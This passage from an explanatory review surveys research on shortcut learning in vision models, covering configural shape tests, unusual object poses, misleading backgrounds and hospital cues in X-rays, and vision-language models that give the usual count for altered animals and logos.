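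Two of Carter and colleagues' own results suggest that the selection did add information. ResNet-20, a smaller network, reached 92.5% accuracy when trained on whole CIFAR-10 pictures but 94.9% when trained on fragments chosen by a ResNet-18. The fragments contain fewer pixels than the pictures, so the extra accuracy probably came from the ResNet-18's choices. The second result is that new ResNet-18s trained on fragments were only 20.9% accurate on whole pictures. Carter and colleagues point out that whole pictures look very different from fragments, so some drop was inevitable. But Ilyas and colleagues' networks, which were trained on perturbed pictures with the wrong labels, did much better on a similar test with ordinary photographs.

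The random pixels are better evidence for the argument about datasets, because no network chose them. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on them were five times as accurate as guessing. On ImageNet, Inception v3's accuracy with random pixels came within seven percentage points of its accuracy with chosen ones. But a tenth of an ImageNet photograph is nearly 9,000 points spread evenly over the frame, enough to form a coarse copy of the whole scene, including outlines. A network trained on such pictures could be recognising the whole object. Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10 fragments, so they couldn't say whether people would recognise it too.

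The remedies had modest effects. Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer, as did deleting a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. The deletion also raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on damaged pictures from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones by one percentage point. An adversarially trained network was still confident about meaningless fragments.

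### The same sixteen pieces, two animals

Erasing pixels leaves the remaining ones in place, so it can't show whether a network uses their arrangement. An earlier test by Baker and Elder cut silhouettes in half and flipped the lower half, but this changes little if the shape is symmetrical. Doshi and colleagues' pairs, such as the wolf and the elephant, avoid both problems because each arrangement of the pieces has its own correct answer.

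The researchers made each pair with a diffusion model. At each step, the model made two predictions of the noise. The first was for the picture as it stood, to make it look more like a wolf. The second was for a copy with its 16 squares rearranged, to make that copy look more like an elephant. The program put the second prediction's squares back in the original order, combined the two predictions and removed some of the noise. The final picture shows a wolf, and rearranging its 16 squares in the same way produces an elephant. All the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, so colour and surface reveal little about which animal is shown.

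The test has 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it labels both pictures correctly. Random guessing among the nine animals would score about 1.2%, or 1 pair in 81. A program that only counted the pieces could label half the pictures correctly and still score zero, because it would have to give both pictures in a pair the same label. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise merely because a model gets worse at recognising textures.

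Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labels | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 74.96% | 77.78% |

The rearranged pieces meet along new edges, and a network might recognise the animal from what appears there. BagNet tests this possibility because its patches include those edges, and none of its three versions got more than four pairs right.

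Of the 72 pairs, the supervised ViT-B/16 got 17 right and SigLIP got 56. A pair counts only if the model gets both pictures right, which exaggerates the gap somewhat. If errors on the two pictures were independent, these scores would correspond to 49% and 88% accuracy on single pictures, which is still a large difference between models that score almost equally on ImageNet. EVA-CLIP, another image-text model, equalled SigLIP's score, while an ordinary ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right. The best models approached the level of people who had seen each picture for three-quarters of a second.

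The test has only 72 pairs, but the 86 models ranked almost identically on a set of 1,440 pairs, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of scores. The pictures are all painted animals from an image generator, which are a narrow sample of the visual world. Doshi and colleagues report that low-scoring models can classify individual pictures from the set, so the unusual style alone doesn't explain their failures.

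These results also limit what the erasing experiments can show. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) compared the smallest sets of pixels sufficient for 15 models to classify an image. Larger models tended to need fewer pixels, and EVA and ConvNeXt stood out from the rest. The paper suggests this may be a sign of overfitting. Yet EVA-CLIP, which is closely related to EVA, is among the best at recognising rearranged pieces. A model may be able to name an animal from a small fragment and also use the arrangement of its parts when the whole animal is visible.

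### Exchanges between distant patches

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through self-attention, so Doshi and colleagues could block particular exchanges and measure the effect. They used DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. In one condition, each patch in a chosen layer could draw only on patches one or two steps away, and in the other, only on patches farther away. An extra list of numbers, which summarises the picture for the final label, could always draw on every patch.

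In the middle layers, the score fell sharply when patches could use only their neighbours, but hardly changed when they could use only distant patches. Each of the 16 pieces is at least four patches wide, so two steps often don't reach the next piece. Blocking exchanges between distant patches had less effect in the early and late layers.

The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on exchanging information between distant patches. Its score started lower and so had less room to fall, but its internal summary of the picture also changed less. Its training had apparently done less to make it relate distant patches.

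In a second experiment, Doshi and colleagues traced the same change without blocking anything, by comparing the models' internal responses to pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar responses than two wolves made from different pieces. In the later layers, the two wolves produced the more similar responses, and sharing pieces no longer made the responses to two pictures more alike. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces produced the most similar responses right through to the last layer.

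A follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), separated information about where a patch is from information about what it contains. In the high-scoring models, the deeper layers kept the layout of positions, while each patch's content gained information from distant patches. This would allow a model to identify an ambiguous black shape as an ear because of what lies below it, while retaining the ear's position.

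### Why more shape bias is not enough

Adversarial training, like training on restyled photographs, raised shape bias but did little to raise the configural shape score. A third method, which keeps only the strongest responses in each layer, also raised shape bias and left the score almost unchanged. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

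This is probably because these methods change which local patterns a network can rely on but don't require it to relate those patterns to one another. Restyling makes fur useless as a clue, but the curve of an ear remains as informative as before, wherever the ear is. Doshi and colleagues mapped which areas influenced a ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures and found that it often still depended on small, richly textured fragments. Adversarial training favours large, high-contrast patterns, but these need not be part of a recognisable whole.

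The configural shape score also correlated more strongly with other abilities than shape bias did. Its correlation with a measure of how much models rely on the object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. For accuracy on noisy pictures, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.62.

Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to training that makes a model relate parts of an image to the whole. DINOv2 learns to make its response to a small crop match another network's response to a larger part of the same photograph. An image-text model has to match a caption for the whole picture to an image that may be only a crop of it. Training a model only to fill in hidden patches, which it can often do from nearby pixels, was not enough to produce high scores. This explanation fits the ranking, but the models also differ in their training data and size, and the researchers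 didn't vary the training objective alone.

How a transformer represents position also matters. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each place in the grid, while other versions represent the distance and direction between two patches. Doshi and colleagues tested five such variants, all trained on labels. The simplest scored 38.89%, and three of the others scored more than 51%, over twice the standard model's 23.61%. Training on labels therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning how parts fit together, although even the best variant scored well below SigLIP.

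## Ordinary photographs: an overturned bus and misleading backgrounds

A school bus can end up on its side after a crash, whereas rearranged animals and cats with elephant skin exist only in experiments. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise familiar objects in positions like this. The group included Anh Nguyen, who had worked on the striped bus study. The researchers changed only the object's position and orientation, and kept its shape, colours and surface the same.

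### Turning a bus in three dimensions

The researchers bought about 100 three-dimensional computer models and kept the 30 most realistic, 20 of them vehicles. Software rendered each model against a plain background so that scenery couldn't affect the results. The main classifier was Inception v3, which correctly labels 77.45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. It correctly labelled 83.23% of the computer-made pictures when the objects stood upright, so computer graphics alone didn't prevent it from recognizing objects.

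The program then chose the position, the distance and three angles of rotation at random, three million times per object. For the median object, the network labelled 3.09% of these pictures correctly. The figure was 3.48% for the school bus, 0.29% for a jeep and 49.88% for an umbrella.

This doesn't mean the network would miss 97% of buses on a road, because random rotation made an upside-down bus as likely as an upright one, and in many of the pictures the object was small and far away. The researchers considered many of the misclassified pictures recognisable, but they wrote that naming an object in an arbitrary pose isn't always a well-defined task.

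Their test of small changes is more relevant to everyday use. They started from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one quantity at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the axis.

The median object received 240 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence. Wrong labels included "spatula" for a street sign and "lawn mower" for a tow truck. Wrong answers tended to have lower confidence than correct ones, with medians of 21% and 41%, so a confidence threshold would have removed many of the errors but not all.

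Real photographs produced similar mistakes. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 internet photographs that Inception v3 had mislabelled and recreated the poses with their models. For photographs that showed unusual poses, the network also mislabelled 98.3% of the recreations.

A likely cause is that people rarely photograph buses from underneath. The researchers compared some of the misclassified bus pictures with all roughly 1,300 school bus photographs in ImageNet and found no close matches. The error rates for balls, which look much the same from every side, provide some support for this explanation. The rate was only 4% to 5% for three footballs, but 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball. The mistakes on those last two were often reasonable, such as "golf ball".

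### Whether the failures carried over

Alcorn and colleagues gave other networks 1,350 pictures of each object that Inception v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. The AlexNet figure is less striking because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. The other networks usually failed to recognise the object too, but they seldom mistook it for the same thing as Inception v3 did. When AlexNet was wrong, it chose the same wrong label 10.1% of the time, and ResNet-50 did so 27.7% of the time.

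YOLOv3 is a better test because it was trained on a different collection of photographs and was correct on 81% of the poses that Inception v3 got right. It was correct on only 24.5% of the poses that Inception v3 got wrong. It recognised the school bus in all 36 upright views but in only 4 of the 1,350 difficult ones.

### Cows on a beach and coyotes in a new place

An object in a normal pose can also cause errors if its surroundings are unusual. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes how Clarifai, a commercial recognition service, labelled photographs of cows. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal.

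Because a few such examples can be hand-picked, the researchers also measured the problem systematically, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They trained Inception v3 to recognise 15 kinds of animal, such as coyotes and bobcats, at ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at the same places on different days and at nine new places in the region. The table shows the error rates.

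| Pictures | Same places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removed most of the scenery and roughly halved the errors, but the error rate still more than doubled at new places, so scenery can't be the whole explanation. Lighting, camera type and angle also differed between places, and some background remained inside the crops.

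### Hospital marks on X-rays

The misleading cue can be much less obvious than a beach. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones.

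The researchers measured how often the network ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random guessing would score 50%. On new X-rays from the two institutions together, the network scored 93.1%, while a rule that ranked X-rays by institution alone scored 86.1%. When they tested the network on each institution separately, where knowing the source could not help, it scored 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at NIH. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 81.5%.

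X-rays contain plenty of information about where they come from. A network trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. The token could be a sign that happened to go with one answer, as glasses may have been for the face recogniser. But most regions of an X-ray were enough alone to identify NIH, so covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem.

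Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They built training sets with the same size and total number of pneumonia cases, but divided the cases differently between the two institutions.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH | Score on new X-rays from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |

The uneven split made the network score much higher on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but lower on X-rays from elsewhere. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between 89.9% and 64.1% is too large to be due to chance. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* later reported a similar problem in systems for detecting COVID-19, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems.

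### Swapping only the background

New hospitals and camera sites differ from the original ones in many ways. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background in *Noise or Signal* by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They sorted the pictures into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

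| Picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own group | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random group | 76.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison, because both kinds of picture went through the same cutting and pasting. Replacing a suitable background with a random one lowered accuracy by six percentage points. The larger drop from the original photographs must have other causes, such as rough edges around the pasted objects.

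Some cases were much worse than the six-point average. The researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that changed the network's answer to the background's group. Backgrounds also contain a lot of usable information. Networks trained on photographs with the objects removed correctly classified roughly 40% to 50% of the original photographs.

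### Why the usual test misses a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that these failures have a common origin. They illustrated this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels.

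Researchers usually test a network on pictures set aside at random from the same collection as its training pictures. These have the same regularities, so the network passes whichever of the three rules it has learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to different corners, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned the shapes' positions. Its training pictures could not have indicated that shape was the intended rule.

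Grass can mislead a program about cows in the same way. Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels. The two animals are equally common, but 95% of the cows and only 5% of the camels stand on grass. Suppose also that a rule based on the animal's outline is right 90% of the time, since some animals are partly hidden.

| Rule | Test from the same source | Photographs taken on beaches |
|---|---|---|
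| Grass means cow | 95% | 50% |
| Outline | 90% | 90% |

The rule that identifies cows by the grass around them scores best on the usual test. In beach photographs, it labels every animal a camel, so it misidentifies all the cows.

A program that used both cues would still have trouble. If the two cues err independently, the odds for an animal with a cow's outline and no grass are

$$\frac{p(\text{cow})}{p(\text{camel})} = \frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.47$$

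which gives "cow" a confidence of only 32%. For pictures from the original source, "camel" really is the better bet. If the outline rule were right 98% of the time instead, the confidence in "cow" would rise to 72%. A program can thus become harder to mislead without ignoring the grass, simply by getting better at recognising outlines.

The example explains why a network would use a reliable shortcut, but not why it might use one instead of an equally reliable outline. Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks tend to learn whatever is easiest for them to extract. Small detectors can pick up the colour and texture of grass anywhere in the picture, whereas detecting an outline requires information from distant parts. Once the network relies on grass, training does little to make it use the outline as well. The usual training methods also favour simple functions.

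How easy a cue is to learn depends on the network's design. A convolutional network applies the same detectors across the whole image, so it wouldn't have learned the position rule for stars and moons. Unless researchers can measure how easy a cue is before training, the explanation is hard to test, because "easy" may only mean whatever the network turned out to learn.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

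A proposed remedy is to test systems on pictures that differ systematically from the training set. Two collections of real photographs serve this purpose, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) still uses both. ObjectNet has about 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual positions, taken from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs that standard models fail to classify. Its creators chose the pictures for their difficulty, so it can measure whether newer models improve but not how often ordinary photographs cause errors.

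### Poses and backgrounds in later models

At least one general-purpose model has closed the gap with people on unusual poses. Ollikka (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that people were very good at recognising such objects, while most of the networks did systematically worse, including ConvNeXt, several vision transformers, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Gemini 1.5 was the exception, with excellent results. These models are now old, so the comparison doesn't give a failure rate for 2026, but it shows that the weakness isn't inevitable.

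SigLIP also struggled, even though a SigLIP model had been one of the best at recognising animals made from rearranged pieces. So a model can apparently be sensitive to how parts fit together and still have trouble when the whole object is turned.

The background gap persisted in a large test published in November 2026. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 ImageNet categories onto 260 backgrounds from which they had erased the original object, producing nearly 954,000 pictures. They ranked the pairings by how similar the pasted object's category was to the erased object's. All 35 models they tested were less accurate on the least similar pairings than on the most similar ones, by 9 to 19 percentage points. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after they adjusted for the objects' size and position and for some objects and backgrounds being harder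 than others.

Two categories are "different" here if classifiers use dissimilar weights to recognise them. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance in the WordNet hierarchy instead, accuracy fell and then rose again as distance increased. The result therefore doesn't show that scenes that look stranger to people are always harder for a network. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance. Natural scenes usually lowered accuracy more than rooms and streets did.

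Some of the errors arose from how the network combined its evidence, after it had found the object. In a ViT-B/16, the final answer was sometimes wrong even though many patches pointed to the correct category. The correct label was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that compared the top two labels, partly by how tightly their supporting patches clustered together, raised accuracy by 5.7 points, though the researchers had chosen its settings on the same pictures they used to test it.

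The 35 models were ImageNet classifiers and one version of CLIP, not the general-purpose models of 2026. Tests of vision-language models have mostly used questions chosen to be difficult. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) built multiple-choice questions from mistakes that misleading associations had caused GPT-4o to make, and the best of 15 models answered only 37.1% correctly. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) used objects that break the usual associations. The small open model LLaVA-NeXT-8B identified the type of object 19% of the time, and a commercial model did so 43% of the time. The weakness persists, but these scores don't measure how often it affects ordinary use. The background also didn't necessarily cause each error, because vision-language models can answer from general knowledge rather than from the picture.

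### Whether more data removes shortcuts

More training data mostly helps a network handle more cases. It removes a shortcut only if the added pictures break the link the shortcut depends on. Ten times as many cow photographs from the same source would still show 95% of the cows on grass.

Xiao and colleagues tested this by training networks on image sets from a quarter to four times the size of their basic set. Accuracy rose with size, but the gap in accuracy between images with suitable backgrounds and those with random ones hardly changed. Yet among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller gaps, even though they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone. Going by the cow example, we would expect this if the networks had improved more at recognising objects than at recognising scenery.

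A larger collection can also introduce a shortcut. Combining X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH made an image's source a useful clue to pneumonia, which it couldn't be within either collection alone. But the network trained on both collections also did better on X-rays from Indiana than networks trained on only one, scoring 81.5% compared with 72.5% and 75.6%. With so few cases from Indiana, the difference may be due to chance, but it could also mean that the network had learned both the shortcut and more about pneumonia.

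Changing the training pictures has a clearer effect. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 percentage points, but it lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs. Training on artificial examples built around misleading associations raised a vision-language model's score on the SpuriVerse questions to 78.4%.

Such training doesn't always extend to new objects. Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of their 30 objects to AlexNet's training set. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same categories it was still 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise particular computer models from many angles, but had learned very little about how another vehicle of the same kind looks upside down. The researchers thought that training on many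 more objects might help, but no suitable collection existed at the time.

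## A fourth stripe on a three-striped logo

The classifiers in the earlier cases gave pictures the wrong name, but a vision-language model can name the subject correctly and still describe it wrongly, because it has also learned what such subjects usually look like. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues, again including Anh Nguyen, showed models a sports shoe with a fourth stripe added to its Adidas-like logo and asked how many stripes it had. The models usually answered three.

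### One altered detail

The researchers changed one countable detail in each familiar subject. They used image generators to give 68 mammals a fifth leg and 23 birds a third, and to alter the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands. They drew the flags, game boards and other diagrams with ordinary software. They rejected unclear pictures by hand and saved the rest in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 files.

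The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests had often used leading yes-or-no questions, so the models' wrong answers might have come from the wording instead of the picture.

Vo and colleagues tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The models scored 100% on unaltered versions of the familiar subjects. The table shows their average results on the test pictures. The last column gives what Vo and colleagues call the bias rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer that would have been right for the usual version.

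| Subject | Alteration | Correct | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | A changed number of stripes, rings or similar parts | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Half the pictures changed to reverse the answer | 50.87% | 49.05% |
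| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The illusions raise the average because they came with yes-or-no questions and half of them were unaltered. The models averaged 11.4% on the other six tasks and were right 23.74% of the time on the altered illusions.

All five models scored low, between 13.88% and 20.25%. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time, so unclear pictures don't explain the models' low scores.

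### Right subject, wrong count

The network that labelled stripes a school bus responded to a pattern that goes with buses when there was no bus. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs correctly identifies the dog, but then relies on what it has learned about dogs in general instead of what the picture shows. Like the shortcuts that classifiers learn, giving the usual number works for nearly every ordinary photograph.

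More direct questions didn't help much. When Vo and colleagues asked whether an altered picture showed the usual version, for instance "an animal with 4 legs", the models were right 25.11% of the time. They also showed the models the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always no, but the models gave it only 11.76% of the time, far less often than if they had guessed.

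Two of the models also rated their own confidence. The ratings averaged 91.25%, although the answers were right only about 18% of the time. These are numbers the models wrote when asked, not a classifier's softmax percentages.

Answering "four" can be a sensible bet if the model gets only weak evidence from the picture. Suppose that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and that the evidence the model extracts from this picture is 100 times as likely with five legs as with four. Bayes' rule then gives

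$$\frac{p(5 \mid x)}{p(4 \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid 5)}{p(x \mid 4)} \times \frac{p(5)}{p(4)} \approx 100 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.01$$

so "four" gets about 99%. If a closer look made the evidence a million times as likely with five legs, the odds would be 100 to one in favour of five. The numbers are invented, and the experiments don't show that models make this calculation. But the example gives two ways to correct the answer: the model can get better evidence from the picture, or it can give less weight to what is usual.

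Image generators have a similar tendency. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

### A pattern the models had never seen

The patterned grids test whether a model needs prior knowledge of a subject to make this kind of error. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model could have learned from the internet how many marks belonged in each cell. In a grid with $G$ rows and $G$ columns, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ normally contained

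$$n(i,j) = \min(i,\; j,\; G+1-i,\; G+1-j)$$

circles or tally marks. Cells at the edge had one, the next ring had two, and so on towards the centre. The researchers changed a single inner cell, for example by removing a mark, and asked how many it contained.

The models answered correctly 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers matched the number that the surrounding pattern implied. A regularity within the picture can therefore cause errors that don't depend on what a model has memorized.

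The expected answer was much less common for the grids than for animals, where it made up 94% of answers. About a third of the answers to the grids were other wrong numbers, compared with less than 4% for animals. Some of the expected answers may also have come simply from counting the marks correctly in the wrong cell, since neighbouring cells in the same ring contain the same number.

### Whether the models simply count badly

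The perfect scores on the original pictures don't show that the models can count, because a model can answer that a dog has four legs without using the picture. Counting is also a known weakness. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students for problems that seem easy to people but that leading chatbots got wrong. No model tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored above 60% on counting objects in pictures. Because the students had looked for failures, the figure doesn't measure how often models miscount in ordinary use.

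But poor counting alone would produce different errors. A model that was often off by one would presumably give a five-legged dog six legs about as often as four. The five models Vo and colleagues tested nearly always gave the usual number.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by using mostly small numbers, which are easier for models to count. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Many of the changes were larger than one, so miscounting by one would not give the usual number. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning switched off.

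Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the errors, the models gave the usual number. They gave it more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when one had been added (22% to 36%).

Counting ability still mattered. On the altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. An experiment by Vo and colleagues also suggests that o4-mini has trouble seeing or counting animals' legs. They showed it labelled examples of animals with normal and abnormal numbers of legs, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%.

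But models can learn to count such legs. Developers trained the small open model Moondream-2B to mark the position of each object, so that a program can count the marks. It counted the legs correctly on 74.36% of the altered animals, compared with an average of 2.12% for the five much larger models. However, it scored only 1.79% on the game boards and zero on the grids.

### What happens to the fifth leg inside a model

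Vo and colleagues also examined a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, which combines a SigLIP image network with a language model. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the image network's output, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for almost every picture.

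A classifier trained on the language model's last layer still reached 89.08%. Most of the information about the extra leg was therefore still present at the end of the network but had little effect on the answer. However, the image generator had edited only the five-legged animals, so the classifiers may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg.

The researchers repeated the test with four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number. The classifier on the image network's output reached 99.42% accuracy and the complete model 65.52%. The complete model did better than it had with animals, but it still often failed to use information that its image network had extracted.

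Alzahrani and colleagues found that when models answered with the usual number, they gave less attention to the parts they had to count. Directing more attention to those parts improved the answers. But Vo and colleagues found examples where attention wasn't the problem. In one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave strong attention to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four".

### Less background, more reasoning

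If recognising the subject triggers the usual answer, hiding clues to its identity should help. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Only about half of that fall came from answers becoming correct. The rest came from answers changing to other wrong numbers.

"Background" here also includes the design around the subject. For some of the diagrams, the researchers changed that design until it looked very different from the familiar original. The gain therefore comes partly from removing distractions and partly from making the subject harder to recognise.

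Alzahrani and colleagues made a more limited change, blurring everything except the parts to be counted. This had a smaller effect, raising accuracy by 4.3 points. Blurring couldn't fully disguise the subject, because a sharp leg or feather may be enough to suggest a bird.

Instructions to look carefully also helped only a little. Telling the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised their average score in Vo and colleagues' tests by 1.87 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.70. Alzahrani and colleagues raised accuracy by 4.3 points by warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic numbers of parts.

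Some models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Across questions, their accuracy first rose with the length of the reasoning, to about 40%, and then fell. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to overthinking, but the models chose how long to reason. They may have reasoned longest on the hardest questions, which would produce the same curve even if longer reasoning did no harm. The bias rate kept falling as the reasoning grew longer, so the models gave the usual number less often even when they didn't find the right one.

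Switching reasoning on and off for the same pictures gives a better test of its effect. When Alzahrani and colleagues did this with four models, reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points.

Tools that let a model crop and enlarge a picture look more promising, but models don't always use them. When given these tools, o4-mini used them on 29.66% of the questions and got about half of those right. Its accuracy over all questions was only 25.08%, about two points higher than without tools on pictures of the same size.

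### Newer models

Vo and colleagues later added two models to their test. Grok-4 scored 17.71%, about the same as the original five, and GPT-5 scored 30.72%. GPT-5 answered 84.72% of the questions about chess pieces correctly but only 4.76% of those about animals.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar result with another set of edited pictures. GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on the original pictures and 15.1% on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 19.5%. Most of the wrong answers again matched the usual number.

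By November 2026, models scored much higher on Vo and colleagues' own questions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used 128 of these questions in *BaseRSI* to test several newer models and their own edited versions of the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 50.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with a finer view | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with a counting procedure | 81.0% |
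| Qwen3.8-27B with both | 91.1% |

To give the model a finer view, the researchers halved the width of its image patches, from 16 pixels to 8. The counting procedure began as a written instruction to count each visible part and not rely on the usual number. The researchers measured how this instruction changed the model's internal responses, then altered 0.23% of its weights to produce a similar change without the instruction.

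These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figure of 17.05%. Vo and colleagues gave seven tasks equal weight, while a sample of 128 questions may contain a different mix of tasks. The amount of reasoning may also have differed. The pictures have been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. Zhang and colleagues developed their edits partly on other questions from the same benchmark, which gave the edited model an advantage on this type of question. Its average gain on five benchmarks not used in development was 6.1 points, compared with 16.4 here.

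Comparisons within the 2026 test are safer. The earlier Qwen3.6-27B scored 41.9%, and the next version in the table scored 33 points higher before any editing. On the *CounterCount* pictures, with reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.1%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 47.5%. Among open models from the same family, larger ones usually did better in that test. Vo and colleagues had found more bias in the larger of two Qwen models and the larger of two Pixtral models, but that pattern evidently doesn't hold for open models in general.

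### The five-legged wolf

Zhang and colleagues examined a few pictures closely and found that their two edits worked on different ones. The unedited Qwen3.8-27B said a five-legged wolf had four legs in all ten attempts, and in one of them it described the picture as a normal walking dog. With the finer view, it answered "five" in all five attempts. The counting procedure alone didn't help in any of three attempts.

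The model answered "four" every time for an Audi logo with five rings, even when the finer view quadrupled the number of units it used to represent the logo. It was right in two of three attempts with the counting procedure alone, and in six of seven with both the procedure and the finer view. In terms of the Bayesian example, the model seems to have needed better evidence from the picture for the wolf, and less weight on the usual number for the logo. There were too few attempts to tell how often each remedy is needed.

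The researchers also gave these pictures to four closed models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They made 21 attempts per picture, using several levels of reasoning effort.

| Picture | Correct attempts out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Car logo with five rings | 9 |
| Shoe with four stripes | 4 |
| Bird with three legs | 0 |
| Wolf with five legs | 3 |

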